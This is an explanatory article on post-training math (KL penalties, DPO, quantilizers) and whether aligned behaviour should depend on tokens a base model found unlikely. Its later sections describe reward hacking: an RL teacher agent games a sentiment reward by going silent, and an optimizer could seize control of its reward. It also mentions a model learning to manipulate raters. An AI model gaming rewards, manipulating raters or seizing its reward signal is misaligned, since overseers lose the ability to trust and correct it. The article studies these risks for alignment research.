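# Should aligned behaviour depend on tokens the base model considered unlikely?

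## What a base model's probabilities mean and how training changes them

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues documents. In *post-training*, developers train the same network to behave as people want an assistant to, for example by answering the question, telling the truth and declining to help with a crime.

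Post-training has to change some of the base model's probabilities, because they reflect whatever people happened to write. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should have knowledge of the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. Post-training can strengthen a continuation that was already fairly likely, or it can lift one that had almost no probability. Whether an assistant's good behaviour should depend on lifting unlikely continuations is disputed in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

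### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. For a given text, the network computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

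The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits doesn't change them. A gap of 1 always makes the token with the higher logit e times (about 2.7 times) as probable as the other. The *logit margin* is the gap between the chosen token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens. These gaps, like natural logarithms of probabilities, are measured in *nats*.

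Each of these probabilities is conditional on the preceding text, so the same token may have a quite different probability after different text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before that token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives this product rule as the starting point of language modelling. The product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, even though every token was by far the most likely one at its position.

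A token's *base probability* is the probability the base model gives it in a stated context. Its *base rank* is its position among all candidate tokens, ordered from most to least likely, with the most likely ranked 1. The *tail* is the set of tokens whose base probability is below a stated threshold, such as 0.01.

### Four ways to train

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the network to imitate example answers, token by token, with the same loss function as pretraining. A base model first acquires the question-and-answer format this way. Lambert shows the change with a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gives the right name and then continues with a jumble of dates, laws and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops. The examples can come from human writers or from other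 models, so they may well contain tokens that the base model considered very unlikely. SFT pushes hardest on those tokens, because the upward push on the logit of the example's token is proportional to 1 minus its current probability. The push is nearly at full strength when the probability is 0.0001, and a tenth of full strength when it is 0.9.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. This training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

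Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and the sampling used in RLHF. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, widening the gap between their log-probabilities, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. RLHF and DPO are both forms of *preference optimization*.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a sum comes to 77 or whether code passes its tests. Lambert points out that if the model solves a problem in all of its attempts or in none of them, every attempt earns the same reward and the training signal is zero. Many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time.

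RLHF and RLVR learn from *on-policy* data, meaning answers sampled from the model during training, so they cannot reward an unlikely token that never appears in the samples. If the decisive token has a probability of 0.0001 and the trainer draws 16 answers to the prompt, the chance of seeing it even once is about 0.16%. *Off-policy* data come from elsewhere, so the trainer can supply the token directly.

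### Four meanings of "unlikely"

People who call a behaviour unlikely under the base model may be referring to any of four quantities, which can differ by orders of magnitude.

A token has a *low base rank* when the base model gives many other tokens a higher probability. Rank limits how high a token's probability can be, but not how low. The token ranked 50th cannot have a probability above 1/50, while the token ranked second may have a probability of only 0.001 if the top token has 0.998.

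A *low token probability* describes one step of one answer, and you can identify it without knowing the alternatives. In an open-ended context, such as the first word of a story, even the most likely token may have a probability of only 0.05.

A base model gives a low probability to practically every exact answer longer than a sentence or two, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. On its own, then, a low probability for one exact answer is almost no evidence about whether a trained model departs from its base.

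The probability of a kind of behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of every wording that counts as that behaviour. Suppose a base model has fifty ways of refusing some harmful request and gives each a probability of 0.2%. Any one wording has a 1 in 500 chance of appearing, but the total probability of a refusal is 10%, so a user who asked a few dozen times could expect several.

Researchers noticed the difference between the probability of an exact answer and the probability of a kind of answer when they tested models on multiple-choice questions. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) observed that different strings for the same concept, such as "computer" and "PC", split a fixed amount of probability between them, so the right option can lose to a wrong one because the right one has more synonyms. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always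 Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this effect for each answer option by taking the total probability of all strings with the same meaning and subtracting the probability of the one string on the list. In the refusal example, the result is 10% minus 0.2%, or 9.8 percentage points that a test of a single wording would miss. This is hard to calculate for free text because nobody has a complete list of the ways to refuse.

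All four depend on the prompt. In Lambert's example, a base model that receives only the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet would. The plain answer is an unlikely continuation of that prompt, but it becomes likely if a few solved questions come first, even though the network hasn't changed. Assistants also receive their prompts inside a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark who is speaking, and a base model may have had little or no training on those tokens. A figure for "the base model's probability of refusing" therefore means little without the text that came before the refusal.

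### The price of a lift

To compare a model before and after training, researchers mostly use the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler). For a trained model and a reference model it is

> KL(trained ‖ reference) = sum over all answers y of trained(y) × ln[ trained(y) / reference(y) ]

The KL divergence from the reference model to the trained model is the average, over answers sampled from the trained model, of how much higher each answer's log-probability is under the trained model than under the reference model, measured in nats. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer. Because the samples come from the trained model, the divergence is large when that model gives substantial probability to answers that were very improbable under the reference model. It increases much less when the trained model stops producing answers that the reference model used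 to produce.

RLHF in its standard form maximizes

> average reward − β × KL(trained ‖ reference)

where β sets the price of each nat of departure. A large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small one gives the optimizer a freer hand. For a fixed prompt, the best possible solution is

> trained(y) = reference(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward of answer y and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

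To prove the formula, we divide the objective by β and flip its sign, so the task is to minimize the average of ln[trained(y)/reference(y)] − r(y)/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives the average of ln[trained(y) / (reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]. Written with Z, this is the KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution in the formula, minus ln Z. Training doesn't change Z, and a KL divergence has its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical, so the best trained model is the one in the formula. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces the same result through statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it for themselves.

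Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes it as an exponential tilt of the starting distribution. In both descriptions, the original probabilities remain a factor in the resulting distribution, but a strong enough reward can outweigh them.

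Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another cancels Z, so the ratio of their probabilities after training equals the ratio before training times exp(reward gap/β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, states the result in this form. Equivalently, the log-odds shift by the reward gap divided by β.

Suppose only two tokens are possible after a prompt. The good one starts with a probability of 0.0001, and the developer wants to raise it to 0.9. Its log-odds must rise from −9.2 to +2.2, a shift of 11.4 nats, which requires a reward gap of 1.14 at β = 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.0001) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9999), or about 8.0 nats. A token that starts at 0.2 needs a shift of only 3.6 nats and gives a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats. The table also includes two cases from the earlier refusal example: refusal in any of its fifty wordings, all with the same reward,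 and refusal in a single stock sentence.

| What training raises to 0.9 | Reference probability | Log-odds shift (nats) | Reward gap at β = 0.1 | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly likely token | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| Refusal in any wording | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| One exact refusal | 0.002 | 8.4 | 0.84 | 5.3 |
| A tail token | 0.0001 | 11.4 | 1.14 | 8.0 |

The reward gaps are small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1.14 means people prefer the good option about 76% of the time. In theory, then, if β is 0.1, a three-to-one preference is enough to turn a 1-in-10,000 token into the normal response. A gap of 0.36, which raises the likelier token's probability from 20% to 90%, would raise the rarer token's to only about 0.4%.

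A token with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because any multiple of zero is zero, whatever the reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the converse, that if the reference gives every option some probability, so does the optimum. Softmax never outputs an exact zero in theory, so the obstacle is sampling. Lifting a token from one in a trillion to 0.9 would take a reward gap of 2.98, only 2.6 times the gap for the 0.0001 token. But a trainer who relies on the model's own samples would need about a trillion of them before the token appeared and could be rewarded.

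This arithmetic measures KL from the base model, but in a real training run the reference model is usually the model after SFT, as it is in Rafailov et al. If SFT has already raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.2, raising it to 0.9 in the preference stage gives a KL of only 1.1 nats. That figure leaves out the increase during SFT, and the KL measured from the base model is still 8.0 nats.

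A total for a whole answer also doesn't show which tokens changed. A change of eight nats over 100 tokens could be a hundred small changes, or it could be one very unlikely token becoming much more likely while the other 99 stayed the same. There is some reason to expect the change to be uneven. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 assign rewards to individual tokens in an instruction-following dataset, and about 36% of the tokens in the preferred answers accounted for 80% of the reward.

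A real network may be unable to represent the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in this case a small β makes the model collapse onto a narrow set of correct answers, because any advantage in correctness eventually outweighs closeness to the base model. Korbak and colleagues show that with no KL penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers and no longer depends on the reference model. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have removed the penalty, partly because automatic checks are harder to over-optimize than learned reward models. In those runs, the base model's probabilities still determine what appears in the samples, but the objective doesn't penalize moving away from them.

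### The question and three answers to it

The formula measures what it takes to raise an unlikely token's probability, but not whether the resulting behaviour is as good as behaviour that was likely from the start. It could be worse in three ways. The behaviour may be brittle, so that changing the sampling settings, reducing numerical precision or training the model further undoes it. It may be hard to predict, because the base model's tendencies are a poor guide to when it will appear and when it will fail. Or the model may perform it less competently, if the knowledge and skill gained in pretraining are tied to continuations that the base model gave high probability and do not carry over to unlikely ones.

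One view is that alignment training should select from behaviour that is already likely under the base model, without making unlikely tokens more likely. Another is that good behaviour must often be unlikely under the base model, and the purpose of alignment training is to make it more likely. A third is that developers should change the base model first, so that good behaviour is already likely when post-training begins.

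## The view that alignment should select from what the base model finds likely

A network pretrained on a large part of human writing can imitate patient teachers and careful doctors, but also liars and bullies. People who hold this view conclude that alignment training only has to select the good behaviour that is already there. On a strict version of this view, a developer who has to raise a token's probability from one in ten thousand is adding something that pretraining didn't supply, and should worry about how well it will last. No single text sets out the whole position, but the closest to a founding document is an experiment from 2023.

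### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats", or style of text it can already produce, to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

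To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model of the time, on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum. The researchers wrote most of the rest in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

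Those rivals are long out of date, but the comparison with Alpaca 65B still matters. Alpaca started from the same LLaMA network and trained on 52,000 examples, yet people liked its answers less than LIMA's. LIMA could also hold a conversation over several turns, although its training set contained no conversations. Adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this. It's hard to see how so few examples could have taught the network to converse from scratch.

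The safety results are weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples partly or fully refused a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. It declined to give out a celebrity's address, yet often complied when the malice was implicit. The test was tiny, and a few hundred more refusals might have fixed the problem. Still, LIMA learned the format of an assistant from this small training set more reliably than it learned to refuse harmful requests.

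*LIMA* is also incomplete evidence for this view, because training on a small number of examples can still move a model far from its base. SFT pushes hardest on improbable tokens, so a few examples, repeated for several passes, can change a token's probability a great deal. For instance, the researchers marked the end of each turn with a new special token, added so that it would carry no meaning from pretraining. A thousand examples were enough to teach LIMA to produce it at the end of every answer.

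*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticizes the hypothesis for leaving "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" undefined. Its supporters have pointed to three different findings: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few of the network's parameters is enough, and that a well-designed prompt is enough. The paper proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures something's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the earlier studies showed only that superficial methods work to some degree, not how much of alignment is superficial.

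Of the three findings, the one about prompts is the best evidence for selection. Prompting doesn't change the network, so anything the base model reliably does when prompted must already have been likely in that context. Whether selection can also explain behaviour that prompting can't produce remains an open question.

### Training as a belief update

The view's mathematical basis is the formula for the best KL-penalized model, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as a belief update. In their simple example of training as pure selection, a dialogue system must never curse. The ideal model gives every string containing a curse a probability of zero, and the base probabilities of all other strings are scaled up by the same factor so that they total 1.

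Suppose the base model gives a plain answer 50% of the time, a rude one 30% and a long-winded one 20%. Banning the rude answer raises the plain answer to 71% and the long-winded one to 29%. The plain answer is still two and a half times as likely as the long-winded one, because the ban carries no information about which of them is better. You can get the same result without any training by sampling from the base model, discarding each rude answer and sampling again.

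This kind of selection preserves the relative odds of the outputs it keeps, so its KL divergence from the base model is the negative logarithm of the share of probability kept. The divergence is 0.36 nats when selection keeps 70% of the base model's probability, 2.3 nats when it keeps 10% and 4.6 nats when it keeps 1%. Selecting a common behaviour therefore requires only a small divergence.

Korbak and colleagues argue that this picture explains RLHF better than reinforcement learning does. Reward maximization without the KL term collapses onto a few high-scoring strings, while methods that minimize a divergence but aren't reinforcement learning get comparable results. They conclude that the KL term accounts for RLHF's success. The equivalence is uncontroversial. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating reinforcement learning for black-box agents, includes a short proof and notes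 that it is the standard justification of variational inference, a long-established method for approximating Bayesian updates.

But in Bayesian updating, strong evidence can overturn a low prior, so a modest reward gap can make a 1-in-10,000 token the normal response. A rule against such large increases in probability would need an added limit on how strong the evidence may be or how far the model may move from the base model. Korbak and colleagues don't propose such a rule, and they concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings like β.

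According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a chosen distance. The paper cites a finding that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty yields a higher score on the measure being optimized, but no more of what that score is meant to measure.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a much stricter limit in a 2016 paper. Taylor was concerned that an AI system that maximizes an imperfect score may well choose an action whose score is badly wrong, such as a trading strategy that makes money by crashing the market. A *quantilizer* instead picks at random from the higher-scoring actions in a trusted distribution.

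A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to do each of them. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their total base probability reaches q. It then samples one of these in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

Since the selected actions had a total probability of q and must now have a total of 1, each of them becomes 1/q times as likely as before. Every other action drops to zero. (If the cut-off falls in the middle of an action's probability, that action gets whatever is left.) So for every action a,

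> quantilizer(a) ≤ base(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which can be anything from zero upwards and which nobody needs to know. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

> expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer samples from the top 1% of the base distribution, ranked by score, and its expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If the base distribution gives a catastrophic action a probability of one in a million, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if the catastrophic action scores in the top 1%.

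According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also showed that no method scores higher under the same guarantee. For the factor of 100 to hold for every possible cost, it must hold for a cost that falls on one action alone, so no action may become more than 100 times as likely. A quantilizer gets the highest score possible under that rule by raising the probability of each action to the limit, starting with the best, until the total reaches 1.

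A KL limit is much looser because it restricts the average log-ratio between the system's distribution and the base's, while the quantilizer restricts the ratio for each action separately. The 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its base, but a different system with the same divergence could perform the one-in-a-million action 38% of the time.

A close relative is easy to build from a language model by sampling 100 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This is almost pure selection. An answer can be kept only if it is among the 100, so its probability can rise at most 100-fold.

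However, the guarantee covers only a single choice. A system that takes the top eighth at each of two successive choices can multiply harm by 64 rather than 8. If it quantilized every token at q = 0.01, the factor would reach 100 to the power of 100 after 100 tokens, so for the guarantee to be useful, the system would have to choose among whole answers or whole courses of action. MIRI also stresses that the guarantee depends on the base distribution. If a base model does something harmful in 1% of its answers to some prompt, a factor of 100 allows the quantilized system to do it every time.

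In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) found that the guarantee is also useful only when the score can't underrate an action by an unlimited amount, though it may overrate one. If ordinary behaviour has large hidden benefits as well as hidden harms, a quantilizer may lose the benefits and multiply the harms, and then only imitation has a guarantee. Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. Maximizers gamed all three (a hopping robot, rewarded for leaning forward, fell over), and quantilizers did better than maximizers on the true goal each time. But quantilizers clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including video pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

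LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. The concept is useful here because it specifies exactly what "staying within the base distribution" would have to mean for the promised safety to follow.

### Predicting people and predicting the internet

Limiting how much training can raise the probability of unlikely behaviour is worthwhile only if people understand the base distribution, and holders of this view think they can. Developers can search the training text and sample the model thousands of times to see how often a behaviour appears and what comes with it. If alignment training keeps to behaviour that was already common, its side effects should be familiar too. There is no such record for a behaviour that had almost no probability before alignment training raised it. That behaviour comes from a reward model or a small set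 of examples, plus whatever the network inferred from them.

In January 2023, Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, defended his earlier work on the method in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He debated critics in the comments, one of whom objected that a base model is safe to use because its outputs are weighted by how the world really is, and that RLHF destroys this property. The critic argued that a model trained to make conversations politer predicts a world like ours but nicer, instead of our own, and that the change may spread to other traits in ways that depend on how the network happens to represent them.

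Christiano answered that most of the differences the critics had noticed came from supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is still prediction, and he couldn't see which safety property a model loses when it predicts human demonstrators instead of internet text. He said the idea felt like magical thinking. Raw prediction of web text is also seldom useful. To make such a model do difficult work, someone has to condition it on something unusual, for example that a future AI system wrote the text. Christiano considered this far more dangerous than imitating people in a lab.

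He did accept one version of the worry. A model trained to get high ratings will probably learn to produce whatever people rate highly, including outputs that earn the rating by harming or manipulating the rater. This problem comes from optimizing for approval and would remain even if every output were a common sort of sentence.

The critics replied that a base model learns from a vast amount of text, while there is far less preference data and it carries the raters' biases, so a model is more likely to learn errors from it. They also argued that a pure predictor can portray a deceiver without being one, because any systematic slant in its predictions would raise its training loss. A fine-tuned model's slant, they said, may serve a goal of its own. Christiano asked what difference this makes to anyone, given that both models produce actions chosen for their effects.

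I think Christiano had the stronger argument about internet text, which is a poor source of examples of trustworthy conduct. The point about quantity still holds, since a few thousand demonstrations do leave more situations uncovered. But it concerns how well the network has learned its target behaviour, and applies whether or not that behaviour was likely at the start. The critics' case for harmful ripple effects rested mostly on thought experiments, and Christiano asked for direct evidence.

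### Why a good predictor leaves room for strange behaviour

Both sides of that exchange treated staying close to an accurate predictor of decent people as fairly safe. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is no longer safe once a capable optimizer starts from that predictor.

An agent can be close to a base model that imitates trusted people and still be far from the people themselves. Suppose the people never take some action, and the base model gives it a probability of 0.001. This error is very small, since the KL divergence of the people's behaviour from the model's is about 0.001 nats. A trained agent that behaves exactly like the base model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the agent sometimes does what they never do.

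Cohen and colleagues show why more data doesn't remove the error, using an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction. It considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators, gives each a starting weight that halves with every additional bit in the program that expresses it, and updates the weights on the data by Bayes' rule.

One hypothesis is that the demonstrators answer questions politely. Another is that they answer politely until someone first mentions a certain unusual event, and reply only with blank lines from then on. Until the data include such a mention, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so the data can't change their relative weights. The second hypothesis has a lower weight only because its program is longer.

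If the strange behaviour is simple, the extra program is short. With 20 extra bits, the odd hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. When the event happens, the predictor must give blank lines roughly that probability, even if every demonstrator would have kept answering politely. This is because nothing it has observed is evidence about what they would do then.

A one-in-a-million probability is negligible if you only sample from the predictor, but an optimizer can seek out that outcome. Switching to blank lines incurs a penalty of about 14 nats. After a few blank lines, the predictor updates towards the odd hypothesis and predicts more of them, so the optimizer can continue with almost no further penalty.

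Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this. For any goal and any event that has never happened before, once the event happens, some policy comes as close as you like to the highest value the imitator's own predictions allow, while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. Apart from a small constant, that limit depends on how short a program can compute the goal, recognize the event, and calculate the value aimed at multiplied by the probability of the history so far. It doesn't depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved or on how long the agent will run.

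The amount of training data matters only indirectly. With more data, more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest unprecedented event takes a longer program to describe. But that length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

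The theorem needs two more premises to support a safety argument. The first is that getting near-maximal reward is dangerous, which would be true if the surest way to get it were to seize control of the reward. The second is that the policy that achieves it is simple, which is plausible because "find whatever maximizes this" is a short program even if the resulting actions are complicated.

Replacing KL with another measure of distance may make things worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the limit is on total variation, which measures how much probability has moved in total, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the score. This holds even when the base model perfectly imitates the trusted people. A KL limit at least rules out actions to which the base model assigns zero probability, but an imitator assigns zero probability to very few actions.

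### The silent teacher

Real networks are not Solomonoff inductors, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation with a student, and plain Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

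The network's design capped the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The researchers had first tried the usual per-token penalty but couldn't find a workable setting. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty stopped mattering, or the penalty was so heavy that the agent learned nothing.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Its first silent turns were improbable and used up much of the allowance. The student then fell silent too, and the rest of the transcript was empty turns, each with a reward of 0.5. Mixtral assigned a high probability to this continuation. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns, which used more of the allowance, but only once. An allowance of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used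 nearly all of it to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

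An allowance of 10 nats roughly corresponds to something the base model would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps responding to a student's remarks with silence in even one in 22,000 of the real conversations behind the training data. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts.

When the conversations were made longer with the same total KL budget, the 10-nat agent produced empty turns about as often as before and the 20-nat agent produced them more often, even though the average divergence per token had fallen. A low KL divergence per token therefore does little to rule out this behaviour in a long transcript.

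The experiment had only three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and the researchers discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little. The judge was a weak model, and silence is a mild form of misbehaviour. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also leaves one premise of the argument untested, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing the reward. The experiment does confirm the mechanism, in which an agent starts a simple pattern with a single move that the base model considers very unlikely, and the base model then predicts that the pattern will continue.

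### An imitator that asks for help

The paper's remedy is to change the imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) had described one that deliberately underestimates the probability of actions. It keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.8. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it queries the demonstrator for an action.

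The method can make it very probable that the true demonstrator is among the leading hypotheses. When it is, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so any agent within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the demonstrator. An action the demonstrator would never take has a probability of exactly zero, whatever the reward. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

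In a toy test, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million hypotheses. About 12,300 of the 32,768 time steps called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The theory shows that requests for help become rarer over time.

This approach has serious drawbacks, however. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator, or a good approximation of it, at the scale of a language model. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible, since the networks might all miss the same thing. Someone also has to be available to answer the requests. And an agent that can only do what its demonstrators might do will be unable to do some of the things that would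 make it better than they are.

Ordinary pretraining instead pushes a base model to keep a little probability on nearly everything, because the loss becomes enormous when a token appears that the model had given almost no chance. Keeping an aligned model close to the base model in KL divergence therefore doesn't rule out rare behaviour. Inspecting tokens one at a time may not reveal the problem either, because most of the silent teacher's tokens were likely, given that the conversation had already gone silent.

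A quantilizer would have limited how much more likely a rare pattern could become. If a pattern starts with a probability of e^−20, or one in 485 million, keeping the best of 100 answers can raise that to at most one in 4.85 million. But the same limit would also keep an equally rare good behaviour rare.

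## The view that good behaviour must often be unlikely under the base model

A limit that keeps rare behaviour rare does little harm if the behaviour people want is already common. Proponents of the second view doubt that it is, because a base model predicts what people write, which is often not what an assistant should say. A low probability under the base model may then mean only that few authors would have written the sentence.

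### What people write and what an assistant should say

Suppose someone asks on a forum how to get into a neighbour's email account. Readers who disapprove mostly scroll past without replying, so most replies come from people willing to help. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that base models by default don't refuse harmful requests. It also found that the internal signal behind a chat model's refusals exists in the corresponding base model, where it is strong on harmful prompts and weak on harmless ones. So a base model's low probability of refusing doesn't mean it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Safety training seems to connect this distinction, already learned in pretraining, to refusals, which rarely followed harmful requests in the pretraining text.

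Admitting ignorance is also unlikely under the base model, because people who don't know the answer to a question seldom post a reply to say so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for a date and telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The paper argues that cleaner data wouldn't cure this, since the training objective would produce errors even from an error-free corpus. Yet pretrained networks often have the information they would need to decide when not to answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a test in which a 52-billion-parameter model estimated the probability that a proposed answer was true. Its estimates were well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it rated 80% likely to be true were true.

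Suppose one author in a thousand gets a maths problem right. A perfect predictor of those authors gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, because it predicts their mistakes too. Better pretraining on the same text would move a model's probability for the right answer towards 0.001 rather than towards 1.

A supporter of selection can answer that these probabilities depend on the context. The right answer may become much more likely after a heading such as "Official answer key", and "I don't know" may become much more likely after a few lines describing a careful adviser. This is a good reply to the first two examples, but it is weaker for the maths problem, because a heading can't supply a solution that the model hardly ever finds. The argument from what corpora contain therefore shows that good behaviour is often unlikely after a plain question, but not that it is unlikely in every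 context a developer could set up.

When no prompt can elicit an unlikely answer, training has to be able to make it likely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this in a small artificial sequence-generation task. With a sparse reward, training couldn't overcome the base model's failure to ever sample the target behaviour. With a sufficiently dense and accurate reward, the model learned behaviour that had almost no probability at the start. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that real RLVR runs rarely raise the probability of tokens the base model found highly unlikely, though the few they do raise may matter.

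### A trade-off between probability and reward

Researchers long assumed that the more probable a text is under a good language model, the better people will think it is. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, review earlier studies in which this held only up to roughly the average log-probability of human writing. Beyond that, more probable text was worse. They then examine how probability relates to quality in a model that has already had RLHF.

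Their argument starts from the formula for the best KL-penalized model. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

> ln trained(y) = ln reference(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z

Now draw a large batch of answers from the trained model and average each term. The average on the left settles near a fixed number, the negative of the trained model's *entropy*. (Entropy is the average of −ln probability over a model's own samples, so it is high when the model spreads its probability over many options.) Z is fixed as well, which leaves

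> average ln reference(y) + average r(y)/β ≈ constant

If one typical batch has a higher average reward than another, it must have a lower average log-probability under the unaligned model. At β = 0.1, a batch whose average reward is 0.2 higher has an average log-probability 2 nats lower.

Chebyshev's inequality makes "typical" precise. The chance that the average over a batch of N answers misses the constant by ε or more is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of the answers' log-probability under the trained model. If the standard deviation is 50 nats, a batch of 200,000 answers has at most a 1.25% chance of missing by a nat or more. Tan and colleagues also prove a stronger bound for Transformers, the standard design for language models, and this bound falls exponentially as the batch grows.

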